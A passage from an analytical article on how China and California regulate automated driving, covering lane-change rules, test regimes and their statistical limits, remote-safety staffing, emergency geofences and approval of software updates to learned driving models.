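Some Chinese drivers hang a weight on the steering wheel to imitate the pull of a hand. City News Service reports that the final standard requires wheels that detect human skin. The committee's 2025 notes don't include this requirement, but they forbid the system from taking the car out of its lane when it can't monitor the driver's eyes. They are also stricter than UN Regulation No. 171, which lets manufacturers switch off the hands-on reminder on motorways.

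The manufacturer decides where the car goes when it stops itself. On a motorway, a system that can propose or start lane changes must be able to change lanes to make this stop. Other systems may stop the car in its own lane, where the car becomes the same kind of obstacle as the trailer in Jiangxi.

### Rules for leaving the lane

One of the draft's rules covers vehicles the car can't see. The car may change lanes only if a vehicle approaching from behind in the other lane could slow to the car's speed without braking harder than 3 m/s² and still be one second behind. If the sensors detect no vehicle, the system has to assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at the speed limit or 120 km/h, whichever is lower. If the sensors reach 80 metres back and the limit is 120 km/h, the draft's reaction time of 0.4 seconds means the car may not change lanes below about 53 km/h. A runtime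 checker can enforce this rule on any planner, and the rule automatically lets cars with longer-range sensors change lanes at lower speeds.

The rules also allow a navigation system to cross a lane line to get round a stationary obstacle, such as a double-parked lorry, to pass a slow pedestrian or cyclist at a suitable distance, or to respond to roadworks and traffic direction. Manufacturers can declare other cases that they consider safe. The system may not cross the line to overtake a slow vehicle. It may enter the oncoming lane only if it has enough space and time to return safely. As an example of a breach, the committee describes a car that moves partly into the oncoming lane, runs out of room and stops there. In one of the track tests, the system meets a stationary vehicle ahead while another vehicle approaches from the opposite direction.

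This is more useful than a ban on crossing the line, and a checker can calculate most of it from distances and speeds. But the notes simply give a stopped vehicle as an example of an obstacle, so the planner or the driver still has to tell a parked lorry from one waiting at a red light.

The draft also distinguishes what a system must do from what it must aim to do, and outside conditions can excuse a failure to achieve an aim. For example, a system must aim not to cross the line when it has detected a risk of collision. If the car crosses the line in a road test because another vehicle suddenly cut in, the assessor consults the manufacturer's documents before deciding whether the car has failed.

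### The standard for Levels 3 and 4

The second standard is closer to the UN framework than to the Level 2 draft. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The standard specifies when the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how to carry it out. Assessors examine the company's safety management and safety file, then confirm the results with track, road and simulation tests. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. TechNode reports that the standard also covers remote assistance.

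China's mandatory standard for L3/L4 automated driving systems replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and sets what SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* calls a legally binding safety floor. A floor defined by how an attentive driver would perform is harder to test than one defined by a specific hazard, such as an overturned car, so the confirmation tests are especially important. They follow separate national test standards, which by themselves are only recommended.

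City governments have added their own limits. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per car or, with approval, one for every three cars, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it isn't authoritative. Even with approval, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need more than 330 officers. That would be enough for the power cut in the earlier example, when a fleet of that size needed 100 remote assistants, but the company would be paying hundreds of people who have little to do on a normal day.

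China also wants better evidence after a crash. A standard in force since January 2026 requires Level 3 and 4 cars to carry a recorder. For Level 2, the draft gave newly approved models until 2028 to record the required data and existing models until 2029, because new hardware takes about two years to develop. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court said courts may order manufacturers to hand over complete records if these are needed to establish the cause of a crash.

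### California's permits and emergency geofences

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its new rules in April 2026. Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, write that manufacturers must submit detailed safety cases, and that the DMV can approve or refuse a permit and revoke it if the vehicles pose an unreasonable safety risk. Companies must complete set amounts of testing and mileage before starting a commercial service. The rules also open the state to driverless heavy lorries for the first time. The rules face political opposition and possible legal challenges.

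A mileage threshold is as easy to check as a track test, but 100,000 miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that a company's cars crash less than once in about 33,000 miles. That is enough to keep a badly flawed system out of service, but the DMV needs the safety case for any stronger assurance.

The most direct limit is the emergency geofence, which lets local authorities temporarily keep driverless cars out of an area. Waymo already restricts its own cars in a similar way when it expects floods. With the geofence, authorities can act even if the company is slow to notice a problem or reluctant to lose business.

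Suppose a gas main breaks and the city closes an area one kilometre across. The city has to define the boundary and send it to each operator. To comply, the operator converts the boundary into a restriction on its map and sends it to its cars. Cars outside the area then plan routes around it, and those already inside have to leave or find somewhere safe to stop.

If two driverless cars enter the area every minute and the order takes five minutes to reach the fleet, ten more cars will go in. A car in the middle, driving at 20 km/h, needs only 90 seconds to get out once it has the order. An operator that wants to comply quickly should therefore first reduce the time the order takes to reach its cars, for instance by letting its software accept a signed order without waiting for an employee to read it. The authority can check compliance afterwards by comparing the cars' recorded positions with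 the boundary.

The order works for any kind of planner because it doesn't depend on how the car makes decisions. It is weaker for cars already inside the boundary, which have to drive out past fire hoses, parked engines and officers waving their arms. Learned planners handle these situations worst. During the San Francisco power cut, a geofence could have stopped more cars from arriving, but it couldn't have moved the ones that had stalled at dark traffic lights. The order also depends on somebody knowing about the emergency, so no one would have set a geofence around the school bus in Austin.

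### How much a published test can show

Fixed tests present every manufacturer's car with the same overturned car, so buyers and regulators can compare results. If a car hits the obstacle, an authority can refuse to approve it without arguing about statistics.

But manufacturers know the tests in advance. They can film overturned cars from every angle, add the recordings to the training data and retrain until the car passes. This makes real overturned cars less dangerous, but passing the test then shows little about how the car would handle a different object. Fail2Drive avoids this problem by forbidding developers to train on its changed routes, but a government can't enforce such a ban on situations it has published in a standard.

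The draft also has each car run each track test only once, so a car can pass a test it would fail half the time. Passing the whole set is harder. If a car has a 10% chance of failing each of the 46 tests, independently, its chance of passing them all is less than 1%. With a 2% chance of failing each, it passes them all 39% of the time. The set therefore catches systems that are poor at many things, but it often passes one with a rare, serious fault.

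Road tests add some variety. The draft requires 72 hours on each type of road where the system can run. A car travelling at up to 100 km/h would cover at most 7,200 kilometres, or about 4,500 miles, in that time. If the car meets a hazard it can't handle about once every 100,000 miles, a test of that length has only about a 4% chance of including one.

The track tests would be harder to prepare for if the standard specified an obstacle's size and let the test body choose its shape, angle and position on the day. Results would be a little less comparable, since one car might get an easier obstacle than another, but a pass would be better evidence that the car stops for things it hasn't been trained on. The committee adjusted some scenarios after six companies supplied cars for trials in 2025. Its notes don't record whether the changes made the tests easier or harder.

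### Approving a model that changes

A test result applies to the software the car was running when it was tested. China regulates later changes through GB 44496-2024, which requires manufacturers to have a management system for software updates and sets technical requirements for the updates. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told City News Service that under the new standards any update affecting automated driving control must undergo safety validation that includes road testing. He represents the industry, not the regulator, and the news report doesn't specify how much testing each update needs.

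The amount of testing required matters for a learned system. If every retrained model had to repeat the draft's full road tests, a system for both motorways and cities would need 144 hours of testing, or 18 eight-hour days, before each release. A company could manage that a few times a year but would struggle to do so every month. If it could choose a smaller set of tests, it would have to decide which behaviour the retraining might have changed, and nobody can tell that from an end-to-end model's code.

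Chinese officials recognise that such models need their own methods. On 10 November 2026, the automotive standards committee published six draft guides on artificial intelligence in vehicles, including one on developing end-to-end models and one on testing systems built around them. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes them as non-mandatory guidance. A draft revision of the road traffic law would give manufacturers a stronger incentive by making them answer for traffic violations committed while automated driving is active, unless they could prove that the system wasn't responsible. The rule would apply to every version of the software, including any that no authority has tested.

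California requires companies to get their permits modified for various operational or technical changes, as Wilson and colleagues explain. A larger service area is clearly an operational change. Retraining is harder to classify, because it can change what the car does at a junction without changing the sensors, the service area or the structure of the software.

Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update to the car's predictions. If the rule doesn't require approval for updates like that, the DMV would not have reviewed it. But requiring approval would also have delayed the November release that fixed the fault, and a 30-day review would have left the cars driving past school buses for another month. To avoid that delay, the DMV could let companies tighten explicit limits immediately, such as by lowering the speed or shrinking the area, and review changes to the model separately. The company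 would then have to restrict the cars until the review was over, perhaps by keeping them off the roads while school buses are running.
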